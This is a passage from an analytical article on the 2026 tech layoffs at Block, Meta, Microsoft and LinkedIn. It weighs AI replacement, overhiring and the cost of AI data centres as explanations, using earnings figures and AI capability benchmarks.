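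The activist investor Irenic had publicly recommended cutting about 1,000 roles before Snap cut that many, according to The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026). The match suggests that the number came more from a savings target than from a count of tasks AI had taken over. But Snap's CEO, Evan Spiegel, could have been under pressure to save money and also right that AI made the cut manageable. If Snap would have kept those employees without the pressure, and needed AI to manage without them, then both causes were necessary and it makes little sense to ask which was the real one.

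### Block before and after the cut

Block, which owns the consumer payments app Cash App and Square, which processes payments for shops, made the deepest cut of the four. Nine months of evidence have built up since.

Block had 3,900 employees in December 2019 and 12,500 three years later, according to figures that Will Slaughter, a critic of the layoffs, posted on X and VentureBeat reproduced. Its headcount peaked at about 13,000 in 2023. The company cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. February's cut reduced its headcount from just over 10,000 to just under 6,000, which is still about 50% more than before the pandemic.

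Dorsey told shareholders that a "significantly smaller team" with the tools Block was building "can do more and do it better". Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer and chief operating officer, gave more detail in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026). For about 18 months, staff had been using Goose, an AI agent Block built to write code, draft emails and automate routine work. With these tools, a credit risk model that used to take a full quarter to build took a fraction of that time.

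Ahuja also cited a 40% improvement per engineer since September. Estrada's account leaves it unclear whether engineers produced 40% more or used the tools 40% more. If they produced 40% more, five engineers could do the work of seven, and a company that wanted no extra output could dismiss about 29% of its engineers. Block cut more than 40% of its whole staff, including people in jobs for which Ahuja gave no productivity figure. So even if engineers did produce 40% more, the gains she described do not explain the whole cut.

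Part of the gap comes from cutting jobs before AI can do them, which Dorsey more or less admitted. He told staff he had chosen to act at once rather than "cut gradually over months or years as this shift plays out." If the shift still had months or years to run, some of the 4,000 people were doing work in February that AI could not yet do.

Overhiring could explain the rest of the gap. Slaughter blamed "an insane COVID overhiring binge" and argued that the layoffs reversed less than half of it, but he counted only February's cut. With the earlier reductions included, Block has cut about 7,000, or more than three-quarters, of the 9,100 jobs it added between 2019 and its peak.

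Other critics had related complaints:

- The entrepreneur Marcelo Lima said that Block had been "massively bloated for years". He pointed out that Elon Musk fired 80% of the staff at Twitter, which Dorsey used to run, before today's AI coding tools existed.
- The Decoder noted that Block had already capped its headcount before any push to use AI.
- Fortune (2026) reported on 7 February that Block was warning hundreds of employees during annual reviews that they might lose their jobs, as part of a wider overhaul. At that point up to 10% of the workforce was at risk.

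Fortune's report is awkward for Dorsey because AI did not improve enough in nineteen days to explain why a 10% cut became one of more than 40%. Ahuja said the decision came from a "two-year journey" and that managers had planned it from the bottom up, without a percentage target from above. Both accounts could be true if a few executives were preparing the larger cut while everyone else went through ordinary performance reviews.

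In a reply to Slaughter on X, Dorsey admitted that Block had overhired during Covid because he had built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, but he said the company had corrected this in mid-2024. He added that his critics were ignoring the complexity of the lending and banking businesses Block had since taken on. His main defence was Block's gross profit per employee, which was about $500,000 in 2019 and, according to Ahuja, stayed roughly there while the company grew to 13,000 people. It then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block's targets implied about $2 million for 2026.

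Block's gross profit per employee stayed flat between 2019 and 2023, which is decent evidence against the charge that it overhired. If Block had hired thousands of people with nothing useful to do, the figure should have fallen. But the evidence is incomplete because Block bought the lender Afterpay in 2022, and income from an acquisition can offset the effect of idle staff elsewhere. The flat figure also shows only that Block was no more overstaffed in 2023 than in 2019.

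The $2 million figure is a much weaker argument. Block was aiming for $12.2 billion of gross profit in 2026, which would have been about $1.2 million per employee if it had kept its 10,000 people. The rest of the increase comes from dividing by fewer employees. Any company that cuts 40% of its staff and keeps its customers will see the same jump, whatever its reason for the layoffs.

### How Block has done since

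Block has kept growing with a smaller staff. Its gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.24 billion, up 22% from a year earlier. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) reported that the company had also raised its profit forecast for the full year. Dorsey said in August that Block was developing products faster than before, according to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026).

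Spending on product development fell by 11% to $636 million in the same quarter. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) credited the improvement in operating profit almost entirely to Cash App's loans, which grew by 40% to $19 billion. A lender can grow that fast by finding more borrowers, without cutting engineers. Gross profit had also been growing by 24% in the last quarter before the layoffs, so the layoffs made little visible difference. *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, therefore reads too much into the lower spending and higher profit when it takes them as a sign that AI was filling the gap left by the dismissed staff.

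The results show that Block can run with about 6,000 people, at least for a few quarters. Dorsey and Slaughter both expected this, but Dorsey thought AI would do more of the work, while Slaughter thought many of the 4,000 dismissed people had never been needed. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would have to know which tasks those people did and who or what does them now, and Block has not published this. Block also has a new reason to credit its tools, because it has begun selling them to other companies, according to 商傳媒.

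If Block had cut too deeply, it would probably have had to rehire many people. Ahuja said in March that it would keep hiring in sales and AI engineering, an ordinary change in the mix of staff. Rather than rehire widely, Block cut more jobs on 4 November. Baller Alert, citing Business Insider, said the cuts affected an undisclosed number of jobs in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. Dorsey had justified the size of February's cut by warning that "repeated rounds of cuts are destructive to morale".

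The November layoffs may be the best example of replacement at Block. The internal notice did not mention AI, but it referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" and moving the remaining employees to harder work. Those tools were probably AI. If so, Block did not mention AI when its link to the layoffs was more direct than in February, when the company attributed a cut with several causes to AI.

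Dorsey's explanation has also changed. On 5 December, Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported that he now attributed the 4,000 layoffs to a chain of command that slowed the flow of information, and to a model with fewer managers. This is compatible with his February note, which mentioned "smaller and flatter teams" alongside AI. But companies had slow hierarchies long before AI, and some removed managers without it.

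### Forecasts and test scores

Dorsey predicted in his letter that most companies would make similar changes within a year, or by February 2027. In a better-known forecast, Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. He repeated the warning about jobs in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, but has since softened it.

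Even the original forecast is hard to use as evidence about the layoffs of 2026. Its deadline is May 2030, so it could be right even if nearly all of the losses are still to come. Entry-level jobs can also disappear without a layoff, if companies stop hiring graduates when older staff move up. The forecast depends on how fast AI is improving, and two measurements of that pace are especially relevant to jobs.

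The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects that clients paid for. Evaluators compare the agent's work with a human professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21% in the same comparison.

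A hypothetical design agency shows why this matters to an employer. It has 100 projects that would each take a designer ten hours without AI, or 1,000 hours in total. The agency tries AI on every project first. Someone spends an hour checking each result, and a designer redoes the failures from scratch.

| Share of AI results good enough to use | Hours checking | Hours redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
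| 2.5% | 100 | 975 | 1,075 |
| 21% | 100 | 790 | 890 |
| 41% | 100 | 590 | 690 |

At 2.5%, the agency would lose time by using AI. At 10% it would break even, and at 41% it would save almost a third of the hours. A manager who tried AI agents in the autumn of 2025 could have been right to give up on them, but that decision could be wrong a year later.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.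 On METR's largely software-based tasks, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Neither result can show that a company cut a particular job because of AI:

- A job is more than a series of tasks. A freelance project arrives with a brief and ends with a delivery, but an employee also has to work out what needs doing, settle disagreements with colleagues and answer for mistakes months afterwards.
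- A model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to notice the other half. METR's 27-hour tasks have answers that can be checked, and plenty of office work doesn't.
- A company may own excellent tools and still dismiss people because sales have fallen. Being able to replace workers is not the same as having done it.
- The dates have to fit. The model that scored 41.3% came out on 9 November 2026, so it cannot have replaced anyone whom Block dismissed in February or LinkedIn in May.

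The Remote Labor Index can also understate AI's effect on jobs. It tests agents working alone and counts a nearly correct project as a failure, even if a person could fix it in twenty minutes. Dorsey and Armstrong were describing people working with AI, and a company can shrink a team from eight to five long before AI can do any one person's whole job. A low score is therefore good evidence that AI can't yet replace workers outright, but much weaker evidence that companies can't reorganise around AI and employ fewer people.

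### What changed after February

The best argument against Hoffman is that his February answer, even if it was right at the time, may have been out of date by December. He was talking about January's layoffs, when US companies were cutting 108,000 jobs. It is hard to believe that AI was directly replacing many of those workers, because a few months earlier the best AI agent had matched a professional on one freelance project in forty.

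METR's figures imply that AI's time horizon grew from about 4.5 hours when Hoffman's podcast episode came out to 8 hours when LinkedIn announced its layoffs and 27 hours in late November. These are rough estimates, counted back from 27 hours at a doubling every 3.6 months, since progress is never that smooth and METR changed its tasks along the way. Still, the time horizon grew from about half a day's work to a full day's, then to most of a week's. Cloudflare's AI use also increased sevenfold between roughly February and May, just after Hoffman had reported that the people he consulted saw no evidence of AI replacing jobs.

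The argument counts only partly against Hoffman, who said "yet" in February and had softened his view slightly by June. It is weaker against his view of the spring layoffs than against the same view repeated now, because managers who cut jobs in May had to use the tools available then or bet on better ones. In February he had predicted that the first substantial losses would come in customer service. Customer operations was one of the departments that Block cut in November, when it told staff that better tools would handle the routine tasks.

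## The case that jobs are cut to pay for AI

Block, Coinbase and Cloudflare attributed their layoffs to what AI could do, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff on 30 April 2026 that Meta was cutting jobs because it had to spend less on people as it spent more on computing. A company can make this kind of cut, a funding layoff, however well or badly the technology works, and could dismiss thousands of people to pay for chips that turn out to be useless.

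### How a data centre can cost someone a job

Imagine a company with $100 billion in revenue and $60 billion in costs, a profit margin of 40%. It decides to buy $60 billion of servers for AI.

1. The company pays for the servers. This is capital expenditure, so the cash leaves at once, but the $60 billion does not count as a cost in that year's profit.
2. Accountants spread the price over the years the servers should last, which they call depreciation. Over six years, it adds $10 billion to annual costs.
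3. The servers also cost money to run, say $2 billion a year. Ordinary software costs very little to supply to one more user, but an AI feature uses computing power every time someone asks it a question.
4. Annual costs are now $72 billion, so the company needs revenue of $120 billion to keep its 40% margin. If revenue reaches only $115 billion, costs are $3 billion too high.
5. Managers look for $3 billion. Depreciation on servers they already own will continue whatever they do, but payroll can fall within months. At $300,000 a year each, 10,000 employees cost $3 billion.

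The six-year life is realistic. According to company remarks reproduced in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years.

The costs of running AI already show in Microsoft's accounts. On 29 April Microsoft (2026) told investors that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying its products, had fallen to 68%. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, blamed investment in AI infrastructure and customers' growing use of AI products.

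The last step isn't automatic, because managers can also buy fewer servers. Hood told analysts in July that if demand changed, Microsoft could slow its purchases of chips, which are the largest part of its capital spending. Payroll is therefore only one of the costs that managers can cut quickly, but cutting it lets a company that believes in AI keep its building plans.

### What the four largest spenders are paying

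When LinkedIn announced its layoffs in May, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were together forecasting about $725 billion in capital expenditure for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web's *LinkedIn becomes the latest name on a 100,000-job tech layoff list* (2026). By the end of October, Fitzgerald put the combined forecast at $720 billion to $740 billion.

| Company | Forecast for 2026, in January | Forecast for 2026, in October |
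|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies' total appears to have barely moved since May, partly because Microsoft changed its accounting. Microsoft's spring forecast was $190 billion. In July, Microsoft (2026) extended the expected life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, which moved some leases into a category that does not count as capital expenditure. The forecast fell to about $175 billion, although its investment plans had not changed. It fell by another $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late. Under the old accounting, the four companies' total would be roughly $735 billion to $755 billion.

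They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital spending, fell by 70% to $62 billion over twelve months. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion.

### Zuckerberg's explanation, and the plan behind it

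On 29 April, Meta raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion. Gerut (2026) wrote in *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast* that investors "flinched". On the earnings call that day, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said that having fewer employees would let the company move faster and help "offset the substantial investments we are making", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Mark Zuckerberg Just Told 8,000 Employees Their Layoffs Are a Line Item* (2026).

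Zuckerberg was blunter with his staff the next day. According to Reuters' account in Hiru News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blames layoffs on capital spending*, he said Meta had "two major cost centers", computing and people, and that investing more in one left "less capital to allocate to the other". He said the cuts had nothing to do with reorganising teams to be "AI native" or with building AI agents that could do staff's work. On 20 May Meta laid off about 8,000 people, 10% of its workforce. Weak business cannot have been the reason, because Meta had just reported a quarterly profit of $26.8 billion on revenue of $56.3 billion.

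This is the clearest statement of the funding explanation by anyone running a large technology company, but it is incomplete. In August, the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) described Project OT (Organisation Transformation), which Zuckerberg and his deputies had drawn up in January. AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, with small groups of people supervising it. Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. According to internal documents, the restructuring was planned in two waves, in May and November.

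The May layoffs were the first wave. Zuckerberg's claim that they were unrelated to the AI reorganisation is hard to reconcile with those documents. Meta replied that Project OT was a scenario-planning exercise and that it had moved thousands of people to new teams working on AI, according to Outlook Business' *Meta wanted AI to replace humans*. But Reuters' sources had already said in March that the cuts were meant both to offset the cost of AI infrastructure and to prepare for AI to do more of the work. Zuckerberg also had an obvious reason to prefer the cost explanation when speaking to employees, who were, by Reuters' account, in open revolt over the plan for AI to do more of the work.

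Meta's decision on the night of 19 May to call off planning for the November wave is more revealing. IANS's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg told staff in June that he expected no more company-wide layoffs that year. Meanwhile, the low end of Meta's capital spending forecast rose by another $10 billion. If spending on computing forced Meta to cut people, the November wave should have become more necessary over those months.

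Managers' expectations of AI had changed in the meantime. Meta's internal data suggested that AI agents were not delivering the hoped-for productivity gains. This also counts against Hoffman's guess that Meta might be the one company where the gains were real. In July Zuckerberg told a staff meeting that agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected, according to The News International's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg admits AI strategy 'miscalculated' after 8,000 layoffs* (2026). The revolt may have mattered as much as the data, but the budget alone does not explain how many people Meta cut. The May layoffs look like a mixture of funding layoffs and anticipatory ones, though even Zuckerberg may not know the proportions.

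### Microsoft's shrinking headcount

Microsoft has been cutting its workforce in several smaller steps. On 29 April, two weeks before LinkedIn's announcement, Hood told investors that the group's headcount had fallen over the past year and would fall again in the fiscal year starting in July. She said the aim was "high-performing teams that operate with pace and agility".

- In April Microsoft offered voluntary retirement to about 8,750 US employees, roughly 7% of its domestic workforce. They qualified if their age and years of service added up to at least 70. Hood expected the programme to cost about $900 million, which GeekWire worked out to be about one day's revenue. It cost less than she expected.
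- On 6 July the company announced 4,800 job cuts in sales, consulting and its Xbox games business, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft product, R&D jobs decline for second straight year, new filing shows*.
- In October it made a voluntary exit offer to about 60,000 people, or 27% of its 223,000 employees. They have until December to decide, and those who accept will leave on 31 December, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer*. The terms match Microsoft's standard severance package, Stan (2026), in *Microsoft buyouts*, reported, so the offer is no more generous than being laid off.

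Headcount was 2% lower at the end of June than a year before. That count predates July's job cuts and most retirements under the April offer, so headcount has probably fallen further since.

None of these statements says that Microsoft is cutting staff to pay for data centres. Amy Coleman, the chief people officer, described the October offer as a way to give employees more flexibility. The connection comes mostly from journalists. Bloomberg Law, for example, mentioned Microsoft's job cuts alongside a "margin-straining" build-out.

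Hood's forecasts give them some support. Microsoft's operating expenses include its researchers' salaries and the computing power they use, and she expects the total to grow by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage this fiscal year. When computing takes a larger share of a budget that managers are holding down, less is left for pay. But Hood also says Microsoft is spending more on "talent", so the company may want fewer employees and be willing to pay some of them much more.

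Amazon has the largest capital budget of the four and cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in two rounds announced between October 2025 and January 2026, but management did not connect the layoffs to the spending. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the cuts to layers of management that had built up between 2020 and 2022.

### Are the savings large enough to matter?

One objection is that layoffs save little compared with the cost of data centres. If each of the 8,000 people Meta dismissed had cost it $400,000 a year in pay, shares and benefits, the company would save $3.2 billion a year, or about 2% of the $140 billion it expects to spend on capital projects in 2026. At the same cost per person, even dismissing its entire workforce of about 78,000 would save only $31 billion a year.

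However, this compares an annual saving with the full price of equipment that will last for years, and it is fairer to compare it with annual depreciation. If Meta divides its spending as Google does, with 65% on equipment that lasts six years, and the rest goes on buildings that last 25 years, then $140 billion of purchases adds about $17 billion to each year's costs. The $3.2 billion saving would cover nearly a fifth of that.

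Saving about a fifth of one year's purchases would matter to a finance chief, but Meta would need more than five such layoffs to cover them all, and it plans to make more purchases next year. Job cuts can reduce the effect of AI spending on profit, but only higher revenue can pay for that spending.

A second objection is that these companies don't need the money. Microsoft had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the quarter to September and gave $10.2 billion to shareholders, according to its *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). It could have kept thousands of people by paying shareholders slightly less. The others can borrow. Amazon's free cash flow was deeply negative, but Jassy told investors, "We can fund this plan."

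Borrowing solves a shortage of cash, but it doesn't improve margins. A company that borrows to buy servers still has to record their depreciation, and it also has to pay interest. Executives answer to investors for margins every quarter, and department heads can't issue bonds to increase their operating budgets. In October an analyst asked Hood how Microsoft could sustain its operating margin (the share of revenue left after all operating costs), which had reached 50%.

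Microsoft supported its margin partly by restraining operating expenses, which grew by only 6% in that quarter while revenue grew by 19%. If operating expenses had also grown by 19%, the margin would have been about 48%. Hood expected the direct costs of Microsoft's products to rise by 26% to 27% in the following quarter, much faster than revenue. When costs rise like this, a manager who wants a steady margin has a strong reason to consider cutting jobs.

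But a company that keeps half its revenue as operating profit is hardly forced to dismiss anyone. Microsoft could accept an operating margin of 48%, and Meta could have covered the whole $3.2 billion with about two weeks of profit. When Zuckerberg said Meta needed to become smaller, he was describing a choice about how much profit to protect. Managers wanted high margins before AI too, so some of these cuts might have happened without it.

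The funding explanation still fits the timing better than overhiring does, because capital spending by the four companies is rising by more than three-quarters in one year. It explains much less about layoffs at companies such as Snap and Coinbase, which are not building data centres on anything like this scale. Smaller firms can face similar pressure if their bills for AI tools grow quickly, but those bills are easier to cut than depreciation.

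### What falling share prices change

Shares in AI companies fell in the autumn of 2026. Alphabet's dropped sharply on 29 October, the day after it reported more than $51 billion of quarterly capital spending, and Amazon's fell by 7% that evening. Spending was one reason, but Alphabet had also grown more slowly than analysts expected, and Amazon gave a cautious forecast for the Christmas season.

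Companies can respond to worried investors by building less or by cutting other costs. At the end of October, the four companies were not planning to build less. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, Alphabet expected a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thought a combined total of $1 trillion was likely.

If they did change course, payroll would remain under pressure for some time. If a company bought $60 billion of servers a year for three years and wrote them off over six, its annual depreciation would rise from $10 billion to $30 billion and stay there for three years after the last purchase. The company would probably have stopped buying because demand had fallen short, so it would have those costs without the revenue it had expected to cover them.

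Falling share prices could also lead companies to delay data centres instead of cutting jobs. Investors who object to the amount of cash going into data centres will not be satisfied by a layoff that saves 2% of it, and delaying one large site could save more than dismissing thousands of people. A delay would also reduce future depreciation, and so reduce the need for later layoffs to pay for AI. In the short term, though, job cuts look more likely to increase than to decrease. The Microsoft employees who accept the exit offer will leave on the last day of 2026, and Hood expects the company's capital spending to accelerate in the following six months.

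## Which explanation fits LinkedIn

Shapero told LinkedIn's staff that the May 2026 job cuts were meant to raise profit and free up money for infrastructure. His explanation resembles Zuckerberg's at Meta and initially suggests a funding layoff. But in August LinkedIn's technology chiefs said they would add no computing capacity for a year, which doesn't fit easily with a plan to move money from salaries to servers.

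### Reading the memo

IBTimes UK published the full text. Shapero began with LinkedIn's mission and wrote that the company had to achieve "a step change in impact" while "continuing to operate more profitably". The word "continuing" suggests that LinkedIn was already becoming more profitable rather than struggling financially. He wanted to have agile teams and shift investment "toward areas such as infrastructure". He wrote that this would require "hard prioritization and tradeoffs", and he announced the job cuts in the next sentence.

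That order is some evidence for a funding layoff. Staff could reasonably conclude that part of the money for infrastructure was coming from their salaries. But Shapero gave no figure for either, and he did not say what he meant by infrastructure. It could mean AI chips, but also ordinary servers, storage, networks or the engineers who maintain them.

The phrase "agile teams" is even vaguer. It would fit a reorganisation around AI, but software companies were calling their teams agile twenty years before AI could write useful code. The Next Web described Shapero's plan as "smaller, more agile teams", but he did not use the word "smaller".

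The Next Web also reported that the memo cited "slower revenue growth", but Shapero wrote nothing about revenue. Reuters found in Microsoft's filings that LinkedIn's revenue growth had sped up in 2026, to 12% in the latest quarter. The error matters because slowing sales would be an ordinary reason to cut jobs and would make AI much less necessary as an explanation. The same article later called the layoffs a decision about profitability rather than sales, which fits the memo much better.

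The timing of the layoffs supports the spokesperson's phrase, "regular business planning", even though it sounds evasive next to a memo about reinventing how people work. LinkedIn had also cut jobs in May 2023 and May 2025. Ashwin Ravi, a software engineering leader whose team lost its jobs in the 2025 round, dated those cuts to 13 May, exactly a year before Shapero's memo. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so managers are probably settling the next year's budgets in May. The California layoffs took effect on 13 July, so most of the savings fall in the new fiscal year.

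This explains the timing of the layoffs better than their cause, because managers can also decide to replace people with software during a regular planning round.

One of Reuters' sources explained the layoffs more specifically, saying that LinkedIn was reorganising teams and concentrating staff in areas where its business was growing. Such a reorganisation need not involve AI, because a company can have the right number of employees overall but too many in some areas. If this was the main reason, LinkedIn should have been hiring in its growing areas, and its headcount should have fallen by less than the number of people it dismissed. No public figures show whether that happened.

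### Headcount and earlier layoffs

Hoffman named overhiring as the cause in his post on X, and LinkedIn did grow quickly in the years he had in mind. Microsoft does not report LinkedIn's headcount separately, but the press published rounded figures when LinkedIn cut jobs. LinkedIn had about 16,000 employees before its July 2020 layoffs, about 20,000 in 2023 and just over 17,500 in May 2026.

Most of LinkedIn's earlier layoffs followed a fall in demand for recruiting, the business it depends on most. Holmes reported in *Microsoft’s LinkedIn Lays Off Staff Amid Hiring Slowdown* that LinkedIn made cuts in its own recruiting department during Microsoft's 10,000 layoffs of early 2023. Bass (2023) covered the October round in *LinkedIn cuts 668 jobs as a tightening job market means fewer companies* and called it the second of the year, apparently leaving out the one Holmes reported. Verdict gave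 figures for 2025 from a California filing.

| Date | Jobs cut | Reason reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | about 960 | the pandemic had reduced hiring |
| Early 2023 | unknown number of recruiting staff | Microsoft was cutting costs as sales slowed |
| May 2023 | 716 | slower revenue growth, and the closure of a jobs app in China |
| October 2023 | 668 | fewer companies were using LinkedIn to recruit |
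| May 2025 | 281 in California | none in the filing |

The 2020 layoffs left LinkedIn with roughly 15,000 people. It then added about 5,000, and by the spring of 2026 it had lost about half of that increase. Another 875 departures would take it to about 16,600. Judging by headcount alone, LinkedIn could still have had some surplus staff from the pandemic years in May.

LinkedIn's revenue growth makes this much less likely. Its revenue was about $8 billion in Microsoft's 2020 fiscal year, $15 billion in 2023 and $19.8 billion in 2026. Dividing by the headcounts above gives about $500,000 per employee in 2020, $750,000 in 2023 and $1.1 million in 2026. Revenue per employee therefore rose by half while LinkedIn was supposedly overhiring, whereas Block's gross profit per employee stayed flat while it was hiring heavily.

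Revenue per employee is a crude measure. Prices rose a lot over those six years, and in 2021 and 2022 employers were recruiting so eagerly that LinkedIn's sales would have grown even if many of its new staff had done nothing. When demand fell in 2023, the company probably had more people than it needed, but it cut jobs at least three times that year. Anyone who thinks the surplus lasted until 2026 has to explain why managers didn't reduce it in 2024.

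The one clear case of LinkedIn reversing a decision from the boom years is its development centre in Tel Aviv, which it was closing in August 2026, according to *לינקדאין סוגרת את מרכז הפיתוח בישראל, עשרות עובדים יפוטרו* (אורבך, 2026). LinkedIn set up the centre in 2022 after buying the Israeli analytics company Oribi for an estimated $80 million to $90 million. The centre employed about 50 people, and only a few will stay to run day-to-day business. Even this example is imperfect, because a regretted acquisition is a different mistake from hiring too many people.

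The 2025 layoffs are a better guide to what happened in 2026 than those of 2020 or 2023. LinkedIn was growing then, and Ravi wrote that the decision had "completely blindsided" his team after eight months of improvement. LinkedIn was therefore already cutting jobs in a healthy business a year before Shapero's memo. The 2026 cut differed mainly in size, with 606 jobs lost in California compared with 281 the year before.

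### What 875 jobs are worth

LinkedIn has not said how much it expects to save. A rough estimate needs only a headcount and a cost per person. Assume that 875 people lost their jobs and that each had cost the company $300,000 a year in pay, shares, benefits and taxes:

875 × $300,000 = $262.5 million a year

This is about 1.3% of LinkedIn's fiscal 2026 revenue of $19.8 billion, and about 0.14% of the $190 billion in capital expenditure that Microsoft was planning when LinkedIn announced the cuts.

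| Jobs cut | Cost per person | Annual saving | Share of LinkedIn's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 606 (California only) | $300,000 | $182 million | 0.9% |
| 875 | $200,000 | $175 million | 0.9% |
| 875 | $300,000 | $262.5 million | 1.3% |
| 875 | $400,000 | $350 million | 1.8% |

Severance would reduce LinkedIn's saving in the first year. If the average departing employee received six months' pay and benefits, the company would save about $130 million that year.

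Saving 1.3% of revenue would raise LinkedIn's profit margin by about 1.3 percentage points if sales didn't suffer, which is worthwhile for a manager told to raise the margin. But LinkedIn was in no danger without the saving. At 12% growth, its annual revenue rises by roughly $2 billion a year, about eight times the saving. Some of that increase goes on extra costs, and outsiders can't tell how much because Microsoft publishes LinkedIn's revenue but not its profit.

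The comparison with Microsoft's $190 billion rules out only one version of the funding explanation, in which LinkedIn's layoffs pay for a noticeable part of Microsoft's data centres. Comparing the saving with depreciation leads to much the same conclusion. If the equipment and buildings last as long as in the Meta example, $190 billion of purchases adds about $23 billion to annual costs, and LinkedIn's saving would cover about 1% of that.

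However, a small saving is compatible with a funding motive. Microsoft could have asked every division for a modest contribution, each trivial against the total. And $262.5 million is large relative to LinkedIn's own computing costs. It would cover a year's depreciation on almost $1.6 billion of servers that last six years, not counting electricity. If LinkedIn was cutting jobs to pay for AI, the money more plausibly went to its own servers than to Microsoft's.

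### LinkedIn's own AI bill

LinkedIn has its own data centres in Oregon, Texas and Virginia. It announced in 2019 that it would move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but shelved the plan in 2022, according to TechRadar's *LinkedIn says it won't be spending big on AI hardware this year* (2026). So when Shapero wrote about investing in infrastructure, he could have meant machines that LinkedIn buys and runs.

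The load on those machines has grown recently. Tim Jurka, a vice president of engineering, told VentureBeat that LinkedIn had switched its whole system for finding posts to show members to large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. LinkedIn also ranks the posts with very large models. Because it has so many members, even a small increase in the cost of filling each person's feed is expensive. Raghu Hiremagalur, LinkedIn's chief technology officer for infrastructure, has said that the cost of answering each query had been climbing steadily while the amount of stored data doubled every year. He called this unsustainable.

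Jessica Jensen, LinkedIn's chief marketing officer, connected such costs to the layoffs in an internal memo quoted by Mediaweek, an Australian trade publication. She told staff that the changes were necessary because "growth is more competitive" and infrastructure costs kept rising. Her explanation is more useful than Shapero's because she described an expense LinkedIn already had, while he described a future investment.

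So far this looks like a good case for a funding layoff. LinkedIn had put more AI into its product, computing had become more expensive, and managers cut jobs to protect profit. But the company's response to its computing costs complicates this explanation.

In August, Hiremagalur and Erran Berger, LinkedIn's chief technology officer for engineering, told Wired that the company would keep its investment in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, flat over its next fiscal year. Its computing and storage capacity would also stay roughly the same. TechRadar, reporting on the interview, wrote that LinkedIn had about doubled the output of its existing GPUs in six months. Engineers kept the chips busier, divided work between them better and used distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. LinkedIn planned to use the spare capacity for new AI features.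 The Information reported that LinkedIn had also replaced some OpenAI models to keep its server costs flat.

If LinkedIn had been moving money from salaries to hardware, its hardware budget should have gone up. There are a few ways to reconcile the two announcements:

- Managers may have changed their minds. The six months of efficiency gains ran from about February to August, so in May they could have seen only part of the improvement and may have expected to need more chips.
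- Flat investment is not zero investment. LinkedIn may have raised its spending earlier and then kept it at the higher level, and it will go on recording depreciation on servers it has already bought.
- By "infrastructure" Shapero may have meant engineers and software more than machines. Getting twice as much work out of the same chips takes a lot of skilled labour.
- He may have cut hardware and payroll for the same reason, to hold down total costs.

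The last explanation needs the fewest assumptions. Shapero was also cutting spending on marketing, vendors, events and offices, and a company cutting all of those would probably be reluctant to buy chips too. The explanation also fits his emphasis on profit. If it is right, rising AI costs were one pressure on LinkedIn's margin, and the layoffs were part of a general effort to improve it.

The spending cuts outside payroll also weaken the case that AI replacing workers explains the whole programme. AI does not host customer events, and the office in Graz would be empty with or without it. The cuts to outside vendors are less clear, because some vendors may have been agencies or contractors that wrote advertisements or tested software, and AI can do part of that work.

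The flat hardware budget may not last. If LinkedIn's stored data did double in a year and its storage did not grow, the company would have to delete or compress about half of that data. More efficient GPUs would not help with that, and doubling the output of its chips would cover only one year of growth if the amount of AI work also doubles each year. If LinkedIn starts buying hardware heavily again while its payroll keeps shrinking, the case that the layoffs were meant to fund hardware would be much stronger.

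### Which jobs went

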